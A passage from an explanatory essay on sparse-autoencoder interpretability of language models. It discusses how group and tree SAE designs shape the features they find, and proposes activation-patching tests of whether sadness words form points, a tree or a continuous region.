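An SAE built from groups will produce groups whether or not the model has them. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic tests, where the number of dimensions of every feature was known, groups matched to one-dimensional features used about seven dimensions on average. Even with a penalty meant to remove unnecessary dimensions, they used about four. Group size also affects the results. On GPT-2, reducing it from six directions to two raised word-family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. One of the six-dimensional groups covered days, months, years and seasons together, so a group doesn't necessarily correspond to a single concept.

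Dictionaries arranged as trees can also group words by sound and spelling rather than meaning. In one of Muchane and colleagues' examples, the parent latent covered words that sound like "pay", and its sub-latent covered the token "Pey". In Temporal SAEs, raising the share of lasting latents from 20% to 50% made it easier to identify which text a token came from and harder to identify its part of speech. Comparing tokens with random earlier ones, instead of their immediate neighbours, had the same effect. The boundary between meaning and wording therefore depends partly on settings that researchers choose.

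Better evidence would come from activations that the new SAE did not shape. Researchers could find each month's position by averaging over sentences, move an activation from March to June, and check that the model's predictions changed to fit June while everything else stayed the same. To show that the shape is continuous, they would also have to show that intermediate positions occur in ordinary text and have intermediate effects, a test the weekday ring failed. To show that the model computes with the shape, they would have to trace the later steps, as Feucht and colleagues did for addition.

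### Three possible structures for sad words

Applied to words for sadness, these ideas make different predictions.

| Structure | "Sad" and "sadness" | "Grief" and "melancholy" | Moving an activation from "melancholy" to "grief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate points | Two points, perhaps close together | Two more points | Predictions change abruptly |
| Tree | One general feature, with separate grammar | Two branches of the general feature | Effects of sadness in general remain, while specific effects switch |
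| Continuous region | Nearly the same position, with separate grammar | Two positions some distance apart | Predictions pass gradually through related moods |

If the words are separate points, it is reasonable to describe each with its own latent, and similar directions mean only that the words are related. A tree that places narrower concepts below broader ones would suit "grief" best, since grief is usually a kind of sadness that follows a loss. It would suit "melancholy" less well, because the word can also describe a mild, reflective or even pleasant mood. "Sadness" is the noun form of "sad", not a narrower kind of it, so placing one below the other would represent a grammatical difference as a difference in meaning.

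In a continuous region, the number of latents would depend on how finely the SAE divided it, and no boundary between two words would be special. Such a region could have dimensions for intensity, duration and whether the mood has a cause. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples. They prove that, in SAEs without a TopK limit, no finite combination of latents, all active at once, can pick out exactly that set if an example outside it lies directly between examples inside it. If "grief" lies directly between other kinds of sadness, no such combination can pick out every kind of sadness except grief. One would also have to check that a grief latent is inactive.

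The model could also combine these structures, with a general sadness feature and a few distinct states around it, much as the weekdays share a plane but form separate clusters. A test like the one for weekdays could distinguish some of these cases. Researchers would take matched sentences about "melancholy" and "grief", move the activations from one to the other in an early layer, and record whether the model predicted text about quiet reflection, tears or a funeral. They would also check whether the unaltered activations for phrases such as "a quiet, lingering grief" fall in between. Sad words, unlike months, have no agreed order, so the researchers would need people's ratings of similarity and intensity to decide what counts as in between. Without such ratings, a fitted curve would prove little, because a smooth curve can fit any four points.
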